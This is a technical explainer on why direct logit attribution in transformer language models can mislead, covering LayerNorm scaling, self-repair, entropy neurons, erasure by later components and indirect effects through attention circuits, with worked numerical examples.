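The first fraction in the brackets is the old logit. The second is the change in the component's vote, measured with the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

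$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta\text{vote}$$

Here "logit" excludes constant terms such as LayerNorm's bias. For head A, $S/S'$ is 2.24. The two terms are $+8.65$ and $-8.94$, which add up to $-0.29$.

The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions and head A supplies most of the stream's length. In a real model, one head is a small part of a stream with hundreds or thousands of entries. But a small change in $S$ can still matter, because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's vote. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's vote is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02 after the ablation. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of about 1.034, the logit wouldn't change.

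The formula implies that removing a component lowers a positive logit only if the component's share of the logit is larger than the fraction by which $S$ shrinks. Head A supplies 57% of the logit of "Paris", and $S$ shrinks by 55% without it, so the logit falls slightly.

The same formula holds for a logit difference. If the right answer leads its rival by 3 logits, a ratio of 1.02 adds back $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$, so a vote of 0.5 on the difference is nearly right. The error grows with the lead. In Rushing and Nanda's example, two tokens are 10 logits apart, and the same ratio adds 0.2 to the gap. In their experience, a head's vote is significant when it exceeds 1 and rarely reaches 4, so 0.2 is not negligible. For the logit of a single token, they centre the logits beforehand, because the size of the formula's first term would otherwise be partly arbitrary.

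A smaller $S$ enlarges all differences between logits by the same factor. This looks like repair if the model already favours the right answer, but if it favours a wrong answer, the wrong answer's lead grows.

### How much does S change in practice?

Whether $S$ shrinks depends on how the component's output lines up with the rest of the stream. If the output was at right angles to the rest, setting it to zero makes the stream shorter. For an output with a fifth of the stream's length, the ratio of the old length to the new is $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$. The stream shrinks more if the output points in a similar direction to the rest. Rushing and Nanda suspect that this is common when a head strongly favours the right word, because other components probably favour it too. A replacement taken from unrelated text restores some length, but it's unlikely to align with the stream in the same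 way.

They tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using a million tokens of text and keeping the 2% where the head's vote was largest. $S$ shrank on almost all of these tokens:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which $S$ shrank |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect clearly, so the percentages may not be typical. They also picked out another head in the same layer, where only the normalisation can respond to an ablation. Zeroing its output sometimes raised the logit of the right word even though the head had voted for it. Zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, which would add about 0.8 to a logit of 15. But the choice of replacement doesn't always matter, since all three replacements changed $S$ by similar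 amounts for one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

To estimate how much of self-repair comes from $S$, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the votes of all later heads and MLP layers from the total repair, and attributed the remainder to the normalisation. Across many layers and models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's vote.

The 30% figure is rough, and Rushing and Nanda call it directional. The remainder was often larger than the vote, so they again used only each head's top 2% of tokens and limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100. With these limits, 30% could mean that $S$ restores about 30% of the vote on most tokens, or the whole vote on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others.

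The figure is a share of the head's vote, but the paper also describes it in some places as a share of the self-repair. If a head's vote is 1, later components restore 0.3 and $S$ restores 0.3, then $S$ accounts for 30% of the vote but half of the repair. In Gupta and colleagues' GPT-2 XL experiment, the normalisation supplied only about a seventh of the repair, perhaps partly because they measured a logit difference between two names, which a change in $S$ affects less.

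*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measures the error in votes. The researchers subtracted each head's output in GPT-2 small from the final stream, recalculated $S$, and recorded the exact change in the logit of the correct next token. They call this change the direct effect, although the definition given earlier holds $S$ fixed. Over 1,000 stretches of 512 tokens, the votes differed from this change by 49% of its average size, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

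By the formula above, the gap between a vote and the exact change is $(S/S' - 1)(\text{logit} - \text{vote})$. The paper's equations don't centre the logits, so if the code doesn't either, part of the 49% reflects the arbitrary zero of the raw logits. The 49% also covers all heads, including the many that contribute little to a given token. It shows that votes can be quite inaccurate at predicting the effect of removing a head, but not that every large vote is off by half.

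To reduce the problem in ablation experiments, Rushing and Nanda suggest either replacing the head's output with something other than zeros or holding $S$ at its original value. With $S$ fixed, any remaining gap between the vote and the effect of the ablation comes from later components. An analyst who wants to know how the model will behave without the head should let $S$ change, as it would in use.

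### Neurons that act through S

A component can also change $S$ without voting for any token. Suppose the stream in the "Paris" example had a third entry that no token's unembedding vector uses, so a neuron that writes only to that entry has a vote of zero for every token. If the neuron writes $(0, 0, 5)$, the final stream is $(7, 1, 5)$, $S = \sqrt{75/3} = 5$, and the logits are 7, 1 and 0, as before. If it writes $(0, 0, 25)$ instead, $S$ rises to 15, the logits become 2.33, 0.33 and 0, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 99.7% to 81%.

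*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that real models contain neurons of this kind. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small for neurons with large output weights but little effect on any particular token's logit. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so weights that stay large probably do something useful.

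These neurons can write so much with so little direct effect because the unembedding matrix barely responds to what they write. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and measure how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response drops to almost zero around the 755th direction, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along the remaining directions, of which there are about a dozen. This lengthens the stream and raises $S$, which moves all the logits closer together.

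To test this explanation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with $S$ free to change and once with $S$ held fixed. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens. For the entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with $S$ fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. For the random neurons, fixing $S$ made no significant difference. Holding $S$ fixed in a vote count therefore seems harmless for most single neurons in the last layer, but it may matter more for a whole head, which usually writes more to the stream than one neuron does.

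Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In the LLaMA model, ablating them changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most likely token, as expected, because dividing all the logits by the same number keeps their order. An analyst can usually ignore these neurons when explaining why the model chose "Paris" over "Rome", but needs them to explain why it gave "Paris" 81% rather than 99.7%, and a vote count would miss their effect.

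Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons by giving GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model predicts the repetition confidently, using induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. One entropy neuron became much more active during the repetition. When the researchers capped its activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore makes the model less certain. On ordinary text, this slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

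The neuron's activation also depends on the induction heads. When the researchers forced the strongest of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell substantially, and ablating two more induction heads brought it close to its level on the first 100 tokens. So a head can affect the model's confidence by activating an entropy neuron, and this effect would not appear in the votes of either the head or the neuron.

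The same paper describes a second type, token frequency neurons, which do have votes. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. A vote count includes them, but their votes almost cancel in a logit difference between two equally common tokens. An analyst who compares only a few tokens could easily overlook their effect on confidence.

One way to find components that act through $S$ is to split $S^2$ in the same way as a logit. With RMSNorm and $d$ entries in the stream,

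$$S^2 = \frac{1}{d} \, x \cdot x = \frac{1}{d} \sum_c c \cdot x$$

where the sum runs over the outputs $c$ of all components. With LayerNorm, the analyst centres the vectors first. In the three-entry example with the stream $(7, 1, 5)$, the neuron that writes $(0, 0, 5)$ accounts for 25 of the 75, or a third of $S^2$, although it has no votes at all. Like votes, these shares describe a single run, so they show which components to examine but not how much $S$ would change without them.

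### Models without LayerNorm

If $S$ were the same for every prompt, votes would give the exact effect of removing a component from the final stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a way to make $S$ constant in existing models. The researchers replaced $S$ in each LayerNorm of the four GPT-2 models with the average standard deviation of the stream at that point, and kept the centring, gain and bias. Elhage and colleagues had hoped batch normalisation would have a similar property, but it performs worse in language models.

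Replacing every $S$ at once ruined the models, so the researchers did it one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each step to let it adapt. They started with the LayerNorms in front of the MLP layers, then moved to those in front of the attention heads, and replaced the final one last. They also added a training penalty to keep the scale of the final stream similar at all positions. The process took 300 training steps and about 1.5 hours on a graphics processor for GPT-2 small, and 800 steps and 26 hours for GPT-2 XL.

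Accuracy fell only slightly on most text. The table gives the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) on a text collection from which the researchers had removed sequences with tokens that were missing from their training text. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on a typical prediction.

| Model | Original | Retrained with LayerNorm | Retrained without LayerNorm |
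|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Training for longer didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered version of the same collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this. They contained tabs or other formatting characters that were missing from the training text, and the loss on individual tokens reached millions. This probably happened because ordinary LayerNorm divides an unusually long stream by an unusually large $S$, whereas a constant scale lets the logits grow without limit.

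In GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, the votes matched the exact change in the logit with an error of 0%. This was guaranteed because the last step is now linear, but it confirms that the code is correct. The error was 58% in the control model, which had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms. The confidence intervals of the two models with LayerNorm overlap widely, so the extra training probably didn't make the votes less accurate.

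But the models without LayerNorm differ from the originals in other ways. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model became more confident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019 (the paper gives 0.0019, but with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020). The researchers found the same three main entropy neurons in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Ablating these neurons raised the loss in the original, had a much smaller effect in the control, and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This is good evidence that the neurons work only through $S$.

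The researchers think that the loss of the entropy neurons doesn't fully explain the overconfidence, since the other layers now also have to handle inputs of varying size. They recommend caution about using the new models as stand-ins for the originals. Votes in a model without LayerNorm are exact for that model, but the original might rely on different components.

The researchers also expected the change to improve attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. It estimates the effect of every patch from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, while activation patching needs a separate run for each patch. The estimate multiplies the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the activation. This works only if the output responds roughly in proportion to the patch. Many people blamed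 LayerNorm for the method's errors. If a patch changes only the length of the stream, LayerNorm's division cancels the change, and the gradient in that direction is zero.

They compared the two methods on 480 prompts with names, like those about Mary and John, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other nonlinear steps in the model probably cause most of the errors. A patch before an early layer passes through many attention softmaxes and MLP layers, which respond nonlinearly even when all the scales are constant.

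The votes became exact because they involve only the last step, from the final residual stream to the logits. Ablating an early head can still change the outputs of later layers, with or without LayerNorm.

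## Can a later component cancel a vote?

A later component can cancel an earlier component's vote by writing the negative of its output. Suppose a head in the first layer adds a vector that gives "Paris" a vote of 4, and a head in a later layer reads that vector and adds its exact negative. Nothing the first head wrote is left in the final stream, but DLA still lists a vote of +4 for the first head and −4 for the second. The total is right, but an analyst who looks only at the largest positive votes would credit the first head with a push towards "Paris" that never reaches the logits.

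DLA multiplies a component's output by the unembedding as if the layers in between had left it unchanged. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this the continuity assumption, meaning that a direction a component writes to the stream stays there until the end. The stream's additive structure guarantees only that each output remains a term in the sum. Two terms can add up to zero, and no later layer can then recover either from the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the continuity assumption when it states that the additive structure ensures that information is preserved from layer to layer.

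### Why a model might clear the stream

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. In GPT-2 small, 144 attention heads and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons all write to a stream with 768 entries. The stream has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so components have to share them. A vector that only the next layer needs takes up space for the rest of the run and can interfere with what later components write. Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free this space, a role they called memory management.

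Janiak and colleagues call the mechanism erasure and define it in three steps:

1. A writing component adds its output to the stream.
2. Later components read this output and use it.
3. An erasing component reads the output and writes a negative version of it.

To measure erasure they use the projection ratio, the proportion of a vector $b$ that is present in another vector $a$:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

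Here $b$ is the writing component's output, and $a$ is either the stream at some later point or another component's output. In the "Paris" example, head A writes $b = (4, 0)$ and the stream after it is $(5, -1)$. The ratio is $20/16 = 1.25$, which is above 1 because the embedding had already put 0.25 of $b$ in the stream. If a later head wrote $(-3, 1)$, its own ratio would be $-12/16 = -0.75$, and half of $b$ would be left in the stream.

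The ratio is linear in $a$, so on a single run the components' ratios add up to the stream's ratio, much as votes add up to a logit. A negative ratio shows that a component wrote against $b$, but it takes an intervention to show that the component read $b$.

### One head in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small transformer that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. It has 4 layers, 8 heads per layer and a stream with 512 entries. On 300 random samples of the training data, they measured how much of each component's output remained in the stream at each later point, as a ratio to the original output. The clearest case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0. Its ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, but the median was 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

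Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently counteracted L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the measurements ranged from 70% to 113%, where values above 100% mean the heads more than cancelled the output.

To test whether these heads respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream that the heads use to calculate their value vectors. The heads attended to the same positions as before but could no longer copy what L0H2 had written. The median ratio of each erasing head fell close to zero, and 0.91 of L0H2's output was still in the stream after the layer 2 attention, compared with 0.12 in the ordinary run. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their value vectors. In the altered run, the share of L0H2's output left in the stream fell after layer 2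 instead, which suggests that later components also erase it if the layer 2 heads don't.

To measure how much this erasure affects a vote count, the researchers counted votes for the difference between the model's top two tokens at every position of 30 samples. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depends on L0H2, which they isolated by subtracting the heads' output when L0H2 was missing from their input. The votes from this part had a correlation of −0.70 with L0H2's votes. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so when L0H2 votes 1 for a token over its rival, the erasing heads typically cancel about 0.61 of that vote.

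The slope is smaller than the 90.7% in the projection ratios. One likely reason is that the projection ratio is measured along L0H2's whole output, while the votes are measured only along the difference between two unembedding vectors, where the cancellation may be less complete. The slope also covers only the part of the erasure that runs through these six heads' value vectors, so L0H2's net vote after the whole model has run could be smaller than 0.39.

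### Four prompts with a misleading vote

Janiak and colleagues then built cases in which a vote count would mislead. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently point the same way as L0H2's output, and for each one wrote a prompt that makes it the natural next word.

| Prompt | Top token | Second token | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
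| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method definition in a Python class | `__` | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a sizeable vote for the correct token on all four prompts. An analyst might conclude that it detects "top" in the first prompt and completes the pair.

The researchers tested this by feeding L0H2 each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length. Its vote for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, and the same happened with the other three tokens. They ran the same test on the four other heads with the largest votes on each prompt, and those votes changed drastically. L0H2 may carry something like a token's position rather than its meaning, since replacement text of the same length leaves positions unchanged.

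Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Two findings each support part of this conclusion. The unrelated-text test shows that L0H2's vote doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't explain why the model chose "bottom" here. A constant vote could still affect the logits, though, just as a LayerNorm's bias raises some logits on every prompt. The random samples provide the evidence that later heads remove most of the vote.

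An analyst can catch a constant vote without knowing about erasure. Replacing L0H2's output on the prompt with its output on other text barely changes its vote, so the direct effect is close to zero. Janiak and colleagues also recommend checking prompts with different right answers, because a head that always favours "bottom" will be wrong about as often as it is right.

### Erasure and ordinary disagreement

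Erasure also explains part of the gap between votes and ablations. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component P votes $x$ for a token. A later component N reads P's output and votes $-0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$ to the logit. Removing P leaves N with nothing to erase, so N's vote disappears too and the logit falls by $0.3x$ rather than $x$. Rushing and Nanda count the $0.7x$ difference as self-repair and call this kind anti-erasure.

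The same two votes can arise without any erasure. N might oppose the token for reasons of its own, such as a different word in the prompt. Or a third component, earlier than both, might cause both votes. Rushing and Nanda point out that this last case isn't erasure either, since P does not cause N's vote. With $x = 2$ and $S$ held fixed:

| Relation between P and N | P's vote | N's vote | N's vote without P | Fall in the logit without P |
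|---|---|---|---|---|
| N reads P and erases it | 2 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| N disagrees independently | 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 2 |
| A third component drives both | 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 2 |

A vote count gives the same two numbers in every row. To tell the first row from the other two, a researcher has to remove P's output, at least from N's input, and see whether N's vote changes.

An ablation that has no effect is similarly ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in two cases. If $f = -x$, then $f$ erases $x$ and the output is always 0. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, then $f$ is a backup and the output is always $u$. The votes in the ordinary run distinguish the two cases, because the eraser has a large negative vote and the backup has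 none.

### One net vote or two?

If N's vote exists only because of P's, there is a good case for adding the two and reporting 0.6. The sum is the net effect of P's output on the logit, and it is fairer for comparing P with components whose output no later component erases. Counting the votes separately also distorts each component's share of the total. If three components vote 4, −4 and 1, the first supplies 400% of the total.

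The net vote is easy to define when the later components are attention heads. If the attention weights and the scale of the layer's input are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of what it reads, so the analyst can split its vote exactly among the components that wrote the input. L0H2's net vote is then its own vote plus the part of each erasing head's vote that comes from L0H2. The rest of each erasing head's vote still counts as that head's own. An MLP layer is nonlinear, so if it reads ten components and lowers a token's logit by 2, each component's share of that reduction depends on the method used to split it.

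A single net figure hides the mechanism, though. By definition, other components read the writer's output before the eraser removes it, and they may depend on a writer whose net vote is near zero. It seems best to keep both rows and add the net figure beside them, but only after an intervention has shown that the writer and eraser are linked. Merging every pair of opposing votes would also merge components with no such link.

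### Evidence from larger models

The GELU-4L result covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues call for further research on whether it generalises. In larger models, the most direct evidence is about late MLP layers. In Chinchilla, for example, some of these layers lower the answer's logit less after an attention layer that supports it is ablated. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers also respond, and that they play a considerably larger role when the ablated layer is early. When layer 23 of 32 is ablated, almost all of the response comes from MLP layers that erase less. McGrath and colleagues add that these MLP layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to the model's own computations. If they respond to whichever token has the highest logit, they erase part of the contribution of every component that supports that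 token, so they aren't paired with any single component.

Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where that layer made up for the most. The neuron that responded most had usually been voting against the right word and did so less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always voted for the right word, so a count by layer would not show this erasure. A few neurons account for much of the effect. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's vote in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of tokens, so an analyst can't just subtract the votes of a fixed list of erasers.

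Neurons that could cancel an earlier component's vote appear to be common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes, in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers adds to the direction it detects, while neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it. The comparison uses only the weights, so it doesn't show how often these neurons are active or which components' output they remove.

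Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, seem to find the opposite order in Llama 3.1 70B. They measured whether each layer's output points along the stream or against it on ten maths problems. After the first few layers, the outputs mostly point against the stream until the middle of the model, then mostly along it. Both results can be true, because a layer may strengthen the stream overall while some of its neurons remove particular directions, as in Pythia-160M. If the 70B result is typical, votes from the early layers deserve the most suspicion. Csordás and colleagues warn that their measure misses any new information a layer writes while it erases, and that it may not transfer well to models that pack many features into overlapping directions.

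The most complete cancellation in large models occurs at very few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, entries of the stream orders of magnitude larger than the rest, in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early attention or MLP layers write these values, and one or a few late ones write values of the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds them and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them. At such a token, the two MLPs should have very large votes that nearly cancel, to the extent that the unembedding responds to those entries. Most counts are done at other tokens, where this doesn't happen.

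Many late components have negative votes without any evidence that they erase something. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies one head in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, that attends to a repeated name and lowers its logit. The heads' direct contributions to that logit are −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27, respectively. These heads may respond to the name in the prompt rather than to another component's support for it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which asks models to count the characters in a word, the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B lower the probability of the correct count. The final attention heads lower it by about 9 percentage points on average and the final MLP layer by about 8. These measurements don't establish the cause either.

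Researchers can also fail to find the source of an apparent late suppression. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first conjectured, from patching the whole stream, that MLP layers 28 to 35 suppress the wrong answer. When the researchers patched each MLP layer's output separately, these layers mainly raised the right answer, and no single one suppressed the wrong answer to a comparable degree. Patching one layer at a time can't rule out small contributions from several layers, and the researchers also leave open the possibility that the final normalisation produced the effect.

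## What does the count miss in components that act through later layers?

If a later component erases a vote, the count still includes that vote, even though its influence never reaches the logits. A component can also be essential to the answer but have no vote, because all of its influence passes through later components.

Suppose again that the stream in the "Paris" example has a third entry that no token's unembedding vector uses. An early head writes $(0, 0, 5)$. As with the neuron that wrote the same vector, $S$ stays at 5, the logit of "Paris" stays at 7 and the head has no votes. But suppose head A writes $(4, 0, 0)$ if this vector is in the stream and nothing otherwise. With $S$ held at 5, removing the early head then lowers the logit of "Paris" from 7 to 3. The early head's direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is −4, but the count gives all the credit for this difference to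 head A.

### Four routes without a vote

A component can influence the answer without a vote in four main ways:

- **It writes at an earlier token.** The logits come from the stream at the last position, so an output at any earlier position has a direct contribution of exactly zero. It can reach the answer only if an attention head moves it. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 157 components write 2,198 vectors, and the count covers 157 of them.
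- **It changes where a later head attends.** An earlier component that alters a later head's query or keys can make that head read a different word and vote for a different token.
- **It supplies what a later head copies or transforms.** A head multiplies what it reads by its value and output matrices, which together form $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. This product can turn a vector that means nothing to the unembedding into one that raises the answer.
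- **It feeds a later MLP layer.** The MLP layers that build the helix for the sum in GPT-J are an example. Attention heads can use this route too: *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports late heads in a Gemma model that have zero votes but still shift the logits when ablated.

These omissions also affect any method that starts from a list of votes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for small sets of components that are sufficient for a prediction, and it picks the candidates by direct contribution. The paper acknowledges that this excludes any component that acts only through others, however much the prediction depends on it.

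### The heads that steer the Name Movers

The circuit for the prompts about Mary and John uses several of these routes. The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not "John" because of four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John). These heads attend from the last position, "to", mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They write a vector that changes the Name Mover Heads' queries, which reduces those heads' attention to "John".

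Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, which works in three steps:

1. Record every activation on the name prompt and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names.
2. Rerun the name prompt with one head's output taken from the other sentence and all other heads frozen at their ordinary outputs. Save the queries that the Name Mover Heads would now compute.
3. Run the name prompt again, insert only these queries, and measure the change in the logit difference.

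The four S-Inhibition Heads caused a large drop on this path. The other heads in the circuit work further back:

| Heads | Where they do their work | What they do | Direct contribution to "Mary" over "John" | What path patching shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" | None, because the position is earlier | An effect through the induction heads' keys |
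| Duplicate-token and induction heads | The second "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared | None, because the position is earlier | An effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' values |
| S-Inhibition Heads | "to" | Steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" | Small | A large effect through the Name Mover Heads' queries |
| Name Mover Heads | "to" | Copy "Mary" | Large | A large effect on the logits |

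Nine of the circuit's 26 heads contribute only through their outputs at positions before "to". They also write something at "to", so a vote count has a row for each of them, but the row describes the output at "to" instead of the earlier-position output that matters.

The heads that the count misses are important. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads from the circuit and measured the remaining logit difference. It was 2.62 for the complete circuit, 2.11 without the three Name Mover Heads, and 0.24 without the four S-Inhibition Heads, which means the model then barely preferred "Mary". The complete circuit scored higher in the earlier test, so these figures are best compared only with each other. The backup heads probably explain why removing the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference so little.

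The S-Inhibition Heads' output also shows why a count by token suits them badly. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in it: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid, whatever name is there. They patched in outputs that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. A rough formula for all their combinations is

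$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31 \, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99 \, s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The larger signal is therefore a pointer to a place in the prompt. No token in the vocabulary corresponds to "the first John's position", so unembedding this part of the output can't reveal its meaning.

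The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the signal passes through two sets of later heads before it affects a vote.

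### Induction in two steps

Induction heads, the copying heads from the entropy-neuron experiment, predict "Lovelace" if a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two attention layers because the streams at "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information at the start, so a head cannot match them.

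If each word is one token, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "Lovelace" to the word before it and writes into the stream at "Lovelace" that this word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a later head computes a query for positions preceded by "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" now matches, so the head attends there and copies "Lovelace" to the output.

DLA easily finds the later head. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens repeated once, two induction heads, in layers 5 and 6, were among the 20 heads with the largest direct contributions to the correct next token. DLA misses the previous-token head's important output because that output is at "Lovelace", while the model makes its prediction at the second "Ada". There, the previous-token head writes about the preceding word, which is irrelevant to the answer.

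Path patching recovers this step. On the name prompts, Wang and colleagues patched each earlier head's effect on the induction heads' keys and found that two heads, in layers 2 and 4, clearly affected the logit difference. On the repeated random tokens, these two heads had the highest average attention to the previous token of any in the model.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps more completely in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then deleted every part whose removal hardly changed the output, and accepted the result if it agreed with the original model on at least 90% of inputs. For a two-layer model that copies strings, the program stores each position's previous token and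 then uses it to find the token to copy. The program sends only the copied token to the logits. It uses the previous token only to decide where the second head attends, so that token's direct route to the output was unnecessary.

The previous-token head acts first and casts no vote, so a fault in it looks like a fault in the induction head. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) examined two-layer attention-only models whose copying had deteriorated because of repeated training data. The researchers used the vote count to identify the induction head, and looked for signs that it was voting more weakly or that other heads were interfering. Both seemed to happen weakly, and the researchers found the damage easier to understand from the model's loss on each token. A weaker vote from an induction head could mean that the head itself is faulty or that the previous-token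 head no longer supplies a good match, and the count doesn't show which.

### When a small vote describes the wrong job

A vote of zero at least suggests that the analyst should look elsewhere. A small vote that makes sense is more misleading. After Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, the S-Inhibition Heads were among the heads with a positive direct effect on the logit difference. An analyst who saw only this might call them weak name movers, although their main job is to steer other heads. (Path patching counts routes through MLP layers as direct, so part of this effect may not be a vote at all.)

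The same confusion can appear in a written explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of this circuit in which GPT-5 writes that the S-Inhibition Heads "actively suppress" the subject's logit. This fairly describes the total effect, since "John" ends up with a lower logit, but it suggests that the heads write against "John" directly. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads attend more to "John" when the S-Inhibition Heads' signal is missing, and that changing only the Name Movers' queries produces a large effect.

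A head's vote at one position can also mislead about its effect at another. On the name prompts, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Their behaviour on repeated text suggests that a count at the second "John" would show them raising the logit of "went" as the next word. This may correctly describe their direct contribution there, but the circuit uses the same output as a pointer to the first "John".

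Huang and colleagues argue that an analyst should multiply a component's output by the matrices of the heads that read it before unembedding it. Suppose an MLP layer writes $c = (0, 2)$ at the position of "France" in the two-entry "Paris" example, and head A, which puts all its attention there, has

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ignoring the normalisation in front of head A, we can read the MLP's output in two ways:

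| Reading | Vector | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembed $c$ directly | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Multiply by $W_{OV}$ first | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Head A turns the MLP's output vector into a vote for "Paris" at the last position. Unembedding the vector directly suggests that the MLP favours "Rome", but the model never unembeds it for that prediction.

Huang and colleagues call the direct reading "illusory" when a component contributes mainly through other components, because it describes a side effect. They also say that many studies still justify such readings only by how plausible the resulting tokens look. Multiplying by $W_{OV}$ isn't enough if the component matters because it changes where a head attends. In that case, the analyst has to pass its output through the query or key matrix and see which positions it matches.

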